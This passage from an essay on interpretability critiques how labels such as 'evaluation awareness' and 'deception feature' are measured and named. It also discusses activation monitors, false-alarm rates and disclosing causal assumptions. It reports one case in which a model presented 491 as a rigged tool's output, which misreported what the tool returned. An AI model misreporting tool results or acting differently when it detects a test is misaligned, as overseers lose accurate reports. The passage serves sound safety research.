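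Their evidence on evaluation awareness is harder to assess. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation of any of them referred to a test or benchmark. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. The measure fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they steered toward or away from awareness.

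But an explanation that mentioned "a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, and a model can recognize the style of a question without concluding that it is being tested. The realistic rewrites also changed the style, so they can't separate recognizing the style from recognizing a test, for the same reason that Devbunova's standard probe couldn't. The steering result is also weakened because the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one that the explanations describe, so the word "test" might have appeared whether or not the model drew any conclusion from it.

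Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly write "NLA-measured awareness", after the abbreviation for their method, and advise using the figure only to compare conditions. That wording is about right. The claim that the method "can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness" is stronger than these tests justify.

### When a label becomes an alert

The wording of labels matters more when people act on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward near-term safety work. Researchers have mostly looked for misbehavior in what models write, including their written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey argues that this shift makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and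 deploy monitors that read activations directly.

Such monitors are most valuable when the written output looks innocent, but then the reviewer also has the least evidence for checking a label. An alert that reads "deception" could decide how the reviewer interprets an ambiguous transcript. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a tool rigged to give wrong answers returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive, and a separate method confirmed that it had worked out 491 beforehand. An alert worded "explanation mentions deception at the answer token" would have included the location, which matters for interpreting the transcript.

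The rule for combining results affects the wording as well. Suppose an explanation wrongly mentions a test once in 1,000 tokens, independently each time. A monitor that checks 50 tokens and flags a transcript if any of them mentions a test will wrongly flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of transcripts. If it checks 500 tokens, it will wrongly flag 39%. "The model was aware in 39% of conversations" would then describe the length of the sample. A usable alert should include the rule, the number of tokens checked and the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic.

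Lindsey also mentions a growing need to investigate unwanted behavior and explain its causes to the public. Readers of these explanations can't inspect the activations, and most will remember only the name. If investigators report that a "deception feature" was active during an incident, people will probably conclude that the model meant to deceive.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal name

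Even when an intervention works, the name rests on assumptions that the result doesn't test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call these identification assumptions, meaning the conditions under which evidence singles out the proposed cause. If steering with an SAE feature changes behavior, the feature has a causal effect, but it may not be a basic unit of the model. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, so someone who used the smaller SAE might never have found the feature to name.

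They propose that authors follow economists, who routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Here is how their five requirements might look for the invented lying-control direction:

1. *Type of claim, in the abstract.* Causal: subtracting the direction reduces lying.
2. *Strategy.* Steering on new tests, compared with random directions of equal size.
3. *Assumptions, numbered in the main text, with the evidence for each.* (a) The score counts lies and doesn't reward silence. (b) The model normally uses this direction when it lies.
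4. *A test of each, or a finding that would count against it.* For (a), count refusals separately. For (b), remove the direction from the unsteered model.
5. *What changes if they fail.* If (a) fails, "lying" has to leave the name. If (b) fails, the direction is still a control, but the paper can't use it to explain the model's ordinary lies.

One coder examined ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of these assumptions. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three partly did so. The other two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were about how such methods go wrong.

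A larger audit of 30 papers is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two people coded the papers independently, but they saw only the title, abstract, type of method, venue and year. They could hardly have found a dedicated section on assumptions in an abstract, though Lin and Liu emphasize that none of the 30 papers had one. The number of papers that substituted a score for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements were settled. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

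The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because a causal claim rests on assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs. A better objection is that authors will paste in the same paragraph every time. Lin and Liu expect this and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could fail. They would also exempt papers that avoid causal language, but a name can suggest a causal claim without using a causal verb. An author could describe the experiments cautiously, keep the name "deception feature" and let readers infer the causal claim. The requirement should therefore cover any name that readers will probably take as causal.

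### The cost of a longer name

Precise names have drawbacks. Nobody will repeat "direction that lowers the lying score on the sales test in Llama-3.1-8B" throughout a paper, and readers who shorten it themselves may choose something worse. Neutral labels like McDermott's G0034 are even harder to remember, and a search for work on refusal won't find them. Shared names also help researchers test each other's claims. Three groups could follow up *H-Neurons* partly because they had a common name for what they were looking for. But a shared name can hide differences, and the sets of neurons called H-neurons were not the same.

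These drawbacks mainly affect people who read the paper, and a definition at first use removes much of the inconvenience. A misleading short name is more of a problem for people who see only the abstract, a feature browser or an alert, and who can't easily correct it. That seems a good reason to accept a slightly longer name, especially since one extra word is often enough. "Lying-control direction" and "error-predicting neurons" are easy to remember, and a search for the behavior will still find them.

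Authors can also print the short name beside a permanent identifier that gives the model, layer and feature number or file. If later tests show that a direction named "lying-control" only shortens answers, authors can rename it "answer-length" and keep the identifier. Anyone who built a monitor using the direction under its old name can then find out what the monitor has been measuring.
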